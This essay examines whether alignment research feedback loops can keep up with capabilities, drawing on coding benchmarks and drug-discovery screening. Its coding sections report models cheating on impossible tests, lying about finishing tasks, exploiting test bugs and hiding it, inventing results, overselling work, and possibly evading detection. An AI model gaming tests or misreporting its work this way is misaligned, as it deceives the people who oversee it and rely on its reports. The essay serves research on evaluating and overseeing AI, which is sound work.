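# Are the feedback loops of AI alignment research fast enough to keep pace with capabilities?

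## Feedback loops in research and the argument about alignment

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and AI capabilities research is work on making those systems able to do more. The same companies do both, often on the same models, and the boundary between the two is unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by experts from many countries, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as the system's propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

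Suppose a capabilities team wants a model to repair more faulty computer programs. The team changes how it trains the model, gives it a few hundred broken programs, and counts how many work afterwards. Now suppose another team finds that the model lies to users whenever a lie makes a task easier to finish. This team also changes the training and counts the lies on a test, but it really wants to know whether the model will lie next year, to people the team has never met, about things the test did not cover.

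Whether alignment research can keep up with capabilities research has become a practical question because AI models now help to build their successors. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a report on experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opens by asking how alignment can keep up. Much of the worry comes from the observation that researchers improve what they can check.

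Three parts of alignment research matter most for that question. Evals are tests of a model's behaviour, ranging from fixed sets of questions to long simulated scenarios. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily judge unaided, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

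### What makes a feedback loop good

A feedback loop in research is one round of trying something, measuring the result, and using the measurement to choose what to try next. (Writers on AI also use the phrase for AI systems that speed up the building of better AI systems, which is a separate process that interacts with this one.) In a typical alignment loop, as researchers at Anthropic describe it, someone proposes a method for removing a fault, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix holds in unfamiliar situations and has not damaged the model's general abilities. They say this loop is slow because researchers' time is scarce.

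Research in a field aims at an outcome, such as patients who get better or a deployed AI that behaves as intended. Outcomes are often slow or expensive to observe, so researchers instead measure a proxy, which is faster or cheaper to observe. In the experiments that Anthropic reported, a small model taught a larger one as a proxy for humans teaching a future AI much cleverer than they are.

Four properties determine how useful a feedback loop is. One is latency, the time between trying something and measuring the result. A ten-minute loop allows 48 rounds in an eight-hour day, each building on the last, while a two-week loop allows 26 in a year. Some loops are far slower. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which is quick to propose but would take years to test for benefits across a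 population.

Cost is separate from latency, because a team with money can run many slow experiments in parallel, but it cannot use the results of one to design the others. Alignment research sometimes has the advantage on cost. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. He adds that this could change quickly if researchers had to start varying pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

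Predictive validity also matters. It is how closely a proxy's ranking of candidates matches the ranking the outcome would give, and statisticians usually express it as a correlation. Finally, it matters whether researchers can safely test the outcome itself. If they can, they will eventually discover that a poor proxy is poor, but otherwise they may have only the proxy to go on.

Wei has a similar list for a different purpose. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. By his definition, a task is verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. These criteria cover latency, cost and validity. They omit safety, which most of Wei's examples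 don't need because a wrong answer to a task such as a Sudoku does no harm.

A measurement can easily be fast without being valid. *Reliability and Validity of Measurement*, a chapter in a university textbook on research methods in psychology, gives the deliberately absurd example of someone who believes that the length of people's index fingers reflects their self-esteem, and so measures self-esteem with a ruler. The measurement takes seconds, costs almost nothing and is extremely reliable, meaning that it gives the same result when repeated. Psychologists generally consider a correlation of 0.80 between two sittings of a test good, and the chapter shows a standard self-esteem questionnaire reaching 0.95 over a week. A ruler would presumably do at least as well, but the measurement isn't valid, because finger length indicates nothing about self-esteem.

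Suppose a research team wanted to copy the methods of the schools whose pupils have the highest self-esteem, and used the ruler to find them. It would pick the schools with the oldest pupils. It would pick the same schools every time and could measure every school in the country in a term, but measuring faster would not help it find the right ones.

Whether a measure looks plausible or absurd is a poor guide to its validity, even if the ruler's flaw is obvious. The same chapter mentions the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, an established questionnaire in which the statement "I enjoy detective or mystery stories" helps to measure the suppression of aggression, which hardly anyone would guess from reading it. Psychologists test such a measure by comparing people's scores with other things that should go along with the trait. For predictive validity, those things lie in the future,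 so somebody has to observe the outcome for at least some of the candidates. A field that never observes its outcome can establish that its proxies are reliable, but it will have a much harder time establishing that they are valid.

### Three kinds of research, or one scale

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they mainly ask whether a well-defined quantity improved. His main example is a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text from the internet. Capabilities research has many such numbers, and alignment research has some too. For example, a team can try to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its trainers' tests.

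"Normal science" is judged by fuzzier standards. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was a good one, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and what untested predictions follow from it. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging such work, which he credits to constant contact with experiments and to formal methods such as proof. Fields struggle where these are weak, as in neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the living brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments. He considers much of alignment research to be normal science with unusually good tools, because researchers can inspect and alter every part of a model and run experiments at the speed of computers. One of his examples is a study which found that penalizing a model for bad intentions visible in its written reasoning hid its cheating without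 removing it. That finding required interpretation as well as counting, but other researchers could test it.

That leaves "conceptual research", where experiments and proofs don't help much and people have to evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and futurism are standard examples. In alignment, Carlsmith includes early proposals for scalable oversight, attempts to define agency, and overall arguments that a given system is safe. Research is conceptual in this sense if it has to be checked this way, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because astronomers could test its predictions. Work can also leave the category when experiments become possible, as has happened with ideas about scalable oversight that researchers could once only debate.

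One reader commented that the essay's three kinds were a distraction, and that Carlsmith should simply have described a spectrum of progress from easy to hard to verify. The reader argued that scientists eventually abandon bad ideas because opponents can keep gathering more direct evidence until the holdouts give in, as in the debate over plate tectonics. Philosophers can't gather that kind of evidence, so bad ideas persist in their field. Carlsmith agreed that ease of checking is what ultimately matters, but thought it still worth asking what makes some things easier to check than others. His answer was again experiment and formal methods.

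*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses something close to the objector's scale. It calls a task crisp if it has clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree, and fuzzy if it doesn't. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people can easily tell whether it is one. On other fuzzy tasks, which the paper calls hard to supervise, human judgement goes wrong systematically, so adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment has many of these, such as deciding what a set of test results implies about a model's real alignment.

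The objector seems right about what matters, with one reservation. "Easy to check" can mean that a check takes little time and few resources, or that it settles the question the researchers care about, and the ruler is easy to check only in the first sense. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave a real example. The commenter looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both. The commenter's explanation was that one measurement rested on a false assumption about what was being measured, and somebody had to stop and think to suspect that. Any account of a feedback loop therefore needs to treat latency and validity separately, and a number that goes up quickly is not yet evidence of progress.

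### The argument in five premises

The argument that alignment will fall behind capabilities draws mostly on work by Carlsmith, work by Bowkis and colleagues, and *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note Griffin wrote for the alignment team at the AI Security Institute. No single source contains the argument in exactly this form.

1. Capabilities research has fast feedback loops, and these loops track what capabilities researchers want.
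2. A fast proxy with low predictive validity does not speed a field up, and it may mislead it.
3. The fast loops in alignment research measure proxies whose predictive validity nobody knows.
4. Nobody can safely test the outcome on the AI systems that matter most.
5. Researchers must solve alignment for each level of capability before AI systems reach that level.

The claim about capabilities research is that its feedback is fast and that it tracks real capability. Bowkis and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks), adjust the training and repeat. Griffin observes that it is hard to say in the abstract whether a research idea is good, but a good idea eventually leads to better scores. The claim about tracking is less secure than the claim about speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation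 gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. But if a company's model does well on benchmarks and disappoints at work, its customers will complain.

The ruler illustrates the second premise, but an absurd example can't show how often or how badly real proxies fail in this way. Drug discovery can provide that evidence, because the field has relied on fast proxies for decades and has also observed its outcomes.

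The argument is only that the validity of alignment's own proxies is unknown, so some of them may be very good. Bowkis and colleagues list behavioural tests, signals from inside the model, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and trials on weaker and safer models. Researchers who use such proxies say much the same about them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents found ways to reduce ten known faults in models, and its limitations section describes the evaluations as "only proxies for deployment misalignment". The experiment also did not establish whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks. Alignment's fast loops are worth having if proxies like these have high validity, but if their validity is low, alignment researchers are in the position of the team with the ruler.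 According to the argument, the two situations look alike to the researchers in them.

In most fields, researchers would correct such errors over time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light must travel. Physicists gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could safely be wrong about the ether for decades. Under the fourth premise, alignment researchers can't rely on such gradual correction, because a failed test of a sufficiently powerful system might itself be catastrophic.

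The last premise sets the deadline, which is that researchers must solve alignment for a given level of capability by the time systems at that level exist. Griffin points out in a footnote that whether alignment research can go "as fast as" capabilities research isn't quite the right question, because the two kinds of progress have no common unit. Alignment might need far less research than capabilities, or far more, so the relative speed of the two fields doesn't by itself determine whether alignment is solved in time. If capabilities improve in small steps, each solution may need only a little work to carry over to the next system. If they jump, researchers may have a single deadline and little warning of it.

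The conclusion is that AI systems will reach some level of capability before anyone has solved alignment for that level, quite possibly while their developers believe they have solved it. The argument would be unaffected if researchers could run alignment experiments as fast as capabilities experiments, because it rests on doubt about what the measurements predict.

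## How quickly coding can be checked

Coding is the easiest place to test both parts of the first premise, how fast the feedback is and how well it tracks what researchers want. Programmers' checks take anywhere from a second to a year, and in 2026 researchers compared some of the fast ones with slower ones.

### From compiler to revenue

Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, once had a small fault. When a program tried to log someone in without giving a username, Django searched its database for a matching user anyway. Two lines of code fixed this by stopping the search if the username or password is missing. Programmers can check a fix like this in several ways.

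A compiler translates code into machine instructions and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Python, the language Django is written in, checks less in advance than many other languages, but it still catches a missing bracket at once. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For the Django repair, a test could attempt a login without a username and check that it triggers no database searches.

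A benchmark combines many such tasks to measure how well an AI model writes code. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for coding, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including the Django fault. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 from an older and less reliable benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests that failed because of the fault now succeed and the tests of everything else still do.

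Before a change goes into a serious project, another programmer usually checks that it is clear, follows the project's conventions and won't cause trouble elsewhere. Then people use the software, often in ways its programmers didn't expect, and eventually its makers find out whether anyone will pay for it. The feedback times below are rough and vary widely between projects.

| Check | Typical latency | What it can miss |
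|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Seconds | Code that runs but does the wrong thing |
| Unit tests | Seconds to minutes | Errors on inputs that nobody tried |
| Benchmark | Hours | Poor style, and work unlike the benchmark's tasks |
| Human code review | Hours to days | Whatever the reader overlooks |
| Use in production | Days to months | Rare faults and unexploited security holes |
| Revenue | Months to years | Harm to people who aren't customers |

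The goal of coding is software that does what its users need. Slower checks measure this more directly, but programmers can remove most mistakes with fast checks and save the slow ones for the rest. For example, a programmer might run the tests fifty times before asking a colleague to read the code.

### Training on the checks

Developers can also use automated checks to train a model, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

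Suppose a model tries to repair a fault sixteen times and four of the repairs pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. One common version of the method weights each attempt by its distance from that average, so training pushes the model towards each of the four successes with a weight of 0.75 and away from each of the twelve failures with a weight of 0.25. If all sixteen attempts had passed, or all had failed, the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

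Developers therefore need a very large number of suitably difficult problems, each with an automatic check. Mathematics and coding supply both. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known one, and a software project's history contains old bugs along with their fixes and tests. Nobody has an equivalent for business strategies or history essays. Developers can ask people to rate such work, or train another model to imitate the raters, but people are slow and expensive, and a model can learn to please the raters without doing the work well.

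Wei's verifier's law predicts that models trained like this improve most where the checks are best. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes experience that fits this prediction. Redwood is an AI safety organisation, and the essay's author had worked extensively with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check. On writing and conceptual work they often barely seemed to try. The author suspects that training caused this, because poor grading of hard-to-check work rewards the appearance of success. The account is largely one person's impression, and the author acknowledges using the models in unusual ways, but expects the same problems to be much rarer in ordinary software work under close supervision.

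### The loop in a capabilities experiment

Research on making models more capable uses the same checks and adds slower ones. Suppose a researcher thinks a different mixture of training text would make a model better at coding. Training a full-sized model on it could take months and a great deal of money, so the researcher instead trains two small models, one on each mixture, which might take hours or days. Measuring how well they predict text takes minutes, and a coding benchmark takes perhaps a few hours. If the new mixture does better, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes to see whether the advantage shrinks before proposing the change for the full-sized model. A small model is a proxy, because some improvements disappear at larger sizes, but the company discovers this when it trains the full-sized model.

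Bugs and other problems in experiments also add to the latency. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety and abilities, describes a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments. Each had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Another test uses 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day. AI can shorten this part of the loop. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on the 41 bugs, but the best of the three models OpenAI compared on the 20 harder problems scored only 5.8%.

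A round of capabilities research often takes days, while a unit test takes minutes, but the round usually ends in a score that the researchers agree matters.

### Code that passes the tests

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated how much such a score means in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Pull requests (PRs) are proposed changes to a project, which its maintainers "merge" if they accept them. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Nearly all of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

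Because maintainers' judgments are inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests. The maintainers rejected changes that were badly written, ignored the project's conventions, broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

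The models had only one attempt each, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after criticism. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and suspects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

Predictive validity concerns ranking, so the benchmark could still be useful for research if the 24-point gap were the same for every model. But the gap varied. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many test failures turned into changes that passed but were badly written, so the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose. A company that watched only the test scores would have overestimated how much more usable code the newer model wrote. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which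 the tests don't measure. METR also found that acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depends on which models are included, and METR treats it as weak evidence.

High scores had already misled people about how useful the models were. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because of those scores.

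The benchmark's tests also contain errors. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is about one in six of the whole benchmark. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one.

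Models sometimes passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, apparently using information from its training data. Given a short hint about the Django login fault, it reproduced the original repair exactly. Models from Anthropic and Google could also recite details of some tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

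OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. The best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months, but a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that failed every broken task could score at most about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of them. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task description left out.

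Checking the tests themselves was slow. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks, for a total of more than 1,400 reviews. But the work was possible because an engineer can see that a test is wrong by reading it alongside the task description and the repair. OpenAI adds that AI models now make such flaws easier to find.

### Cheating on the tests

Rewarding a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat when cheating is the easiest way to pass. The model might edit a test, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Developers measure this with tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so they can count every pass as a cheat without judging the code.

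Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from impossible coding tasks as examples of errors in current models' work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The two figures come from different tests and measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest.

The 45% figure comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, and thezvi's commentary on the card, *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also reports it. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a summary for software developers, an instruction not to cheat reduced the rate to 12.5%. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had also cheated 45% of the time by default, but the instruction reduced their rates only to 25% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic had apparently made its models better at following an instruction not to cheat,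 but no less likely to cheat without one.

The 29% figure comes from tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, and OpenAI published it in the GPT-5.5 system card. On the same task, GPT-5.4 lied in 7% of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10%. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. These rates depend heavily on what counts as a lie. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, a stricter definition of deception cut GPT-5's rate on the impossible task from 57% to 2.1%.

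Serious misbehaviour is much rarer in ordinary work, which usually has an honest solution. OpenAI took recordings of its own employees' coding sessions with AI, had GPT-5.5 continue them in simulation from various points, and used another AI system to grade the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI found level 3 misbehaviour in 0.01% of cases and none at level 4. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse on real tasks from OpenAI staff. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that in about 1 in 400 of these tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data without permission or inventing research results.

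Cheating can also make a measurement unreliable. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, METR's estimate for the model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable.

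Not every new model has been worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, as much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. But a lower rate of misbehavior is hard to interpret. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection, and that testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule this out.

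### What a proof leaves unchecked

A mathematical proof is a stronger check than any set of tests. Tests try particular inputs, and most programs have too many inputs to try them all. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. In formal verification, someone states a property in a precise language and writes a proof that the code has this property for every permitted input. A separate program then checks each step of the proof. The proof can come from a careless human or a dishonest AI, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

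When people write the proofs by hand, proving that software is correct takes more work than most projects can spare. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's other software, took 20 person-years.

A proof about a program covers only the property that somebody wrote down. If someone proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, it could still crash on a larger input or give wrong answers. Proofs about software also generally assume that the hardware works as described.

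The people who write down the property can make mistakes too. A programmer could prove that a payroll program follows its tax rules exactly even though the rules are wrong. If AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of programming will become what Bowkis and colleagues call a crisp task, but people will still have to decide what to prove, which is a fuzzier task.

### Why coding tolerates imperfect checks

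Coding does very well on two of the four properties of a feedback loop, latency and cost. A test takes seconds and costs almost nothing, and even a benchmark takes only hours. Its predictive validity is more mixed. Tests catch many real errors, and METR found only one case among 27 tasks it examined where they rejected a change that maintainers would have accepted. Passing tests is much weaker evidence that the code is worth having, and weaker still when a model has seen the answers or learned to cheat.

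Programmers can rely on fast checks that sometimes miss errors because they can usually test the outcome safely. If Django's programmers make a mistake, a user will probably report it, and they can release a fix. A company can give a new version to one percent of its users, watch for errors, and return to the old version within minutes. When a fast check misses an error, these slower checks have a good chance of finding it, and programmers can then add a test so that it doesn't return.

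Engineers can improve coding benchmarks by comparing the results with code they understand. SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024, and by February 2026 OpenAI had abandoned it because engineers had found serious faults this way. They also found serious faults in its replacement.

Some software faults can do serious harm before anyone fixes them. A security hole can go unnoticed for years until somebody exploits it, and a fault in a pacemaker or an aircraft may kill people. Programmers in those fields test for longer, release new versions less often, and use proofs where practical.

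The first premise therefore holds for most coding, although in a weaker form than the speed of the tests might suggest. Bowkis and colleagues write that the properties capabilities researchers aim for are generally easy to measure. This is true of whether code passes its tests, but it is much harder to measure whether anyone should use the code. Imperfect proxies are still good enough for coding, as long as people notice their errors before they do much harm.

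## What faster screening did for drug discovery

Drug companies, like programmers, run quick checks before slow ones. They test many compounds in the laboratory, then the best in animals, and then a few in patients. Over several decades the laboratory tests became far faster and cheaper. The number of new medicines that resulted is therefore evidence on the second premise, about fast proxies with low predictive validity.

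### From target to trial

To find a new antibiotic using the approach the drug industry had adopted by the mid-1990s, biologists first choose a target, usually a protein that the bacterium needs to survive. They produce the protein in quantity and design an assay, a laboratory test of whether a compound interferes with it. Robots then run the assay on the company's collection of compounds, often hundreds of thousands of them, in a process called high-throughput screening. A compound that interferes with the protein is called a hit.

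A hit is hardly ever good enough to be a medicine. It may act too weakly, poison human cells or break down before it reaches the infection. Chemists make and test variants of it, and a compound that looks worth developing becomes a lead. They keep improving the lead until the company is willing to test it in animals for safety and some effect on the disease. A phase I trial then checks safety in a few dozen people. A phase II trial looks for signs of benefit in perhaps a few hundred patients, and a phase III trial compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands.

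Screening is one of the quicker steps in developing a drug. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions* reports that a laboratory can test millions of compounds in a few months, but chemists may also need months to make a handful of variants of a single hit. Animal experiments often take weeks. Phase I usually takes months, and phases II and III together usually take years.

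Costs also rise along the way. One assay in a screen costs very little, while a large phase III trial can cost more than $100 million. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, put the cost of getting one candidate to phase I at roughly $100 million, including the cost of earlier failures. Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs a biotechnology company, told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that around 90% of projects then fail in people, although presumably nearly all of them had worked in mice and cells.

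Even if a company could screen its whole compound collection overnight, it would finish its phase III trial only a few months sooner. Faster screening was useful mainly because it let companies test more compounds in the same time, which they hoped would lead them to better ones.

### More compounds, fewer drugs per dollar

Drug companies got many more compounds to test. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists this and other gains. Through the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, which makes large numbers of compounds by joining the same building blocks in different ways, let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many in a year. The cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps biologists find drug targets, became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.

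Over the same period, new drugs became much more expensive to find. Adjusted for inflation, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. After almost seven halvings, a dollar of research in 2010 produced about a hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950. Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

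FDA approvals held at 20 to 30 drugs a year until around 2010, while spending grew far faster. The agency has approved about twice as many a year since. Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars have been roughly flat since 2010. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay Scannell wrote for the OECD, describes a modest improvement over the same years, partly because companies turned to rare diseases, so each new drug now has fewer patients who could take it.

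Approvals are a crude measure of success. A COVID vaccine given to billions of people and a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life each count as one approval. Standards for approval have also changed since the 1960s. But the OECD essay finds a decline on other measures too, including the industry's financial return on its research since about 2000.

This trend was already decades old when companies adopted high-throughput screening, so screening can't have started it. But screening didn't reverse the trend either, even though it made the first stage of the process far faster and cheaper.

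### Seventy screens for an antibiotic

The drug company GSK ran one of the best-documented screening campaigns, which Payne and colleagues described in 2007. *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* (Hopkins, Bickerton and colleagues, 2011) summarises the results. Over seven years, GSK studied more than 300 possible targets in bacteria and showed that 160 were essential to the bacteria's survival. It screened its compound collection against 70 of them. Sixteen of the screens produced hits, and five led to leads. By the time the results appeared, GSK was still pursuing only one series of leads.

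Scannell and colleagues report that GSK ran 67 screens, each covering up to 500,000 compounds, and found no broad-spectrum candidate (one that works against many kinds of bacteria) worth testing in patients. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens against 60 antibacterial targets, and none produced a credible candidate.

Gerhard Domagk had done much better in the early 1930s with a few hundred dyes, which he tested on bacteria in culture and on infected mice. In 1932 one dye protected the mice but had no effect on the cultured bacteria, because an animal's body has to convert it into the active drug. Work on that dye led to Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. The dye would presumably have failed a screen against an isolated protein.

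The later screens tested compounds on isolated proteins, so they could not show whether a compound would reach its target inside a living bacterium. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, attributes the screens' failure partly to compounds that could not get through the bacterial envelope, the layers that enclose the cell. Bacteria also pump out many compounds that do get in. The choice of targets may have been poor too, since bacteria may not need the same genes in a patient as in a laboratory dish.

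Hopkins and colleagues add that most effective antibiotics attack several proteins at once. Penicillin and its relatives, for example, block a group of proteins, several of which bacteria can lose without harm. A biologist looking for single proteins that bacteria can't live without would overlook these proteins.

The compounds may have been at fault as well as the proxy. The review *Antibacterial Discovery* argues that the companies' collections contained little that resembled an antibiotic. Antibiotics are often larger and more complicated than the molecules chemists usually make. If the collections held no good candidates, even a perfect test would have found none. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's choice of chemicals was very limited too. They take more seriously the objection that GSK had set itself a harder task than Domagk, who needed only a drug against one group of bacteria.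 But they point out that companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s with tests that Domagk would have recognised.

GSK's screens were a failed replacement for a slow method of discovery that, according to Lewis, had already collapsed because of diminishing returns. *Recent advances and challenges in antibacterial drug development* (Silver, 2022) reports that the last new class of antibacterial drugs to be developed was discovered in 1984, before companies began screening targets from bacterial genomes. The screens' failure still supports the premise, because tens of millions of quick, cheap, repeatable tests brought GSK almost no closer to a drug.

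### Where screening found drugs

Antibiotics may be an unusually difficult case. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, studied all 259 drugs the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Seventy-five were first-in-class, meaning they act on the body or a pathogen in a way no earlier drug did. Of these, 50 were small molecules and 25 were biologics, such as antibodies.

The alternative to starting with a target is phenotypic screening, in which researchers look for a useful effect on whole cells or organisms and often work out the mechanism later. These tests generally handle fewer compounds, according to *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development*. Breakthroughs' *Phenotypic Drug Discovery Modern Successes* reports that 28 of the 50 small molecules came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based work. The result surprised many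 people in the industry, which had spent the previous two decades moving towards target-based work.

Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, extended the count to 2013 and found the opposite, attributing 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based approaches. They suggested that the earlier count had come too soon, because drugs take so long to develop that many approved around 2000 came from projects that began before the new methods were widespread. The earlier 28 and 17 are also all small molecules, whereas the 113 include biologics, and researchers who develop an antibody nearly always begin with a known target.

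Neither count shows which approach works better for the same money, because neither includes failed projects. If companies ran ten target-based projects for every phenotypic one, 78 drugs out of 113 would be a poor return. A target-based drug also may not have come from a high-throughput screen, since chemists sometimes design a compound to fit a protein whose structure they know. But the later count does show that tests on isolated targets can produce new kinds of medicine.

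Swinney and Anthony also found that target-based screening had been the more successful approach for follower drugs, which work by the same mechanism as an earlier drug. Predictive validity would explain this. Once one drug has helped patients by blocking a protein, an assay on that protein becomes a much better guide to which other compounds will help.

Hepatitis C treatment is a clearer success for fast screening. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could barely grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. They could run assays on single viral proteins, but such assays tend to be poor predictors of how well an antiviral drug works in patients. About ten years later, Lohmann and colleagues created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside human liver cells. A replicon lacks the genes for the virus's outer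 parts but keeps the machinery the virus uses to copy itself. Researchers could add a gene that makes the host cell glow, then use the glow to measure how well compounds stopped the copying in thousands of samples.

Companies then screened large collections this way. According to Scannell and colleagues, replicons were critical to discovering most of the first drug classes that attack the virus directly, and to developing all of them. Those drugs cure the disease quickly, whereas the treatment they replaced often failed and was hard for patients to tolerate. The replicon was less realistic than the whole virus, but it included the part that mattered. It took a decade to build, and testing thousands of compounds was not worthwhile until it existed.

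### Other reasons drugs became expensive

Several explanations for Eroom's law are unrelated to bad tests. In the 2012 paper, Scannell and his coauthors called one of them the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new musician would struggle if listeners expected every song to beat the Beatles and could get the whole Beatles catalogue for almost nothing. Drug companies face similar competition from old drugs, which stay effective after their patents expire and often fall to about 10% of their former price. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%.

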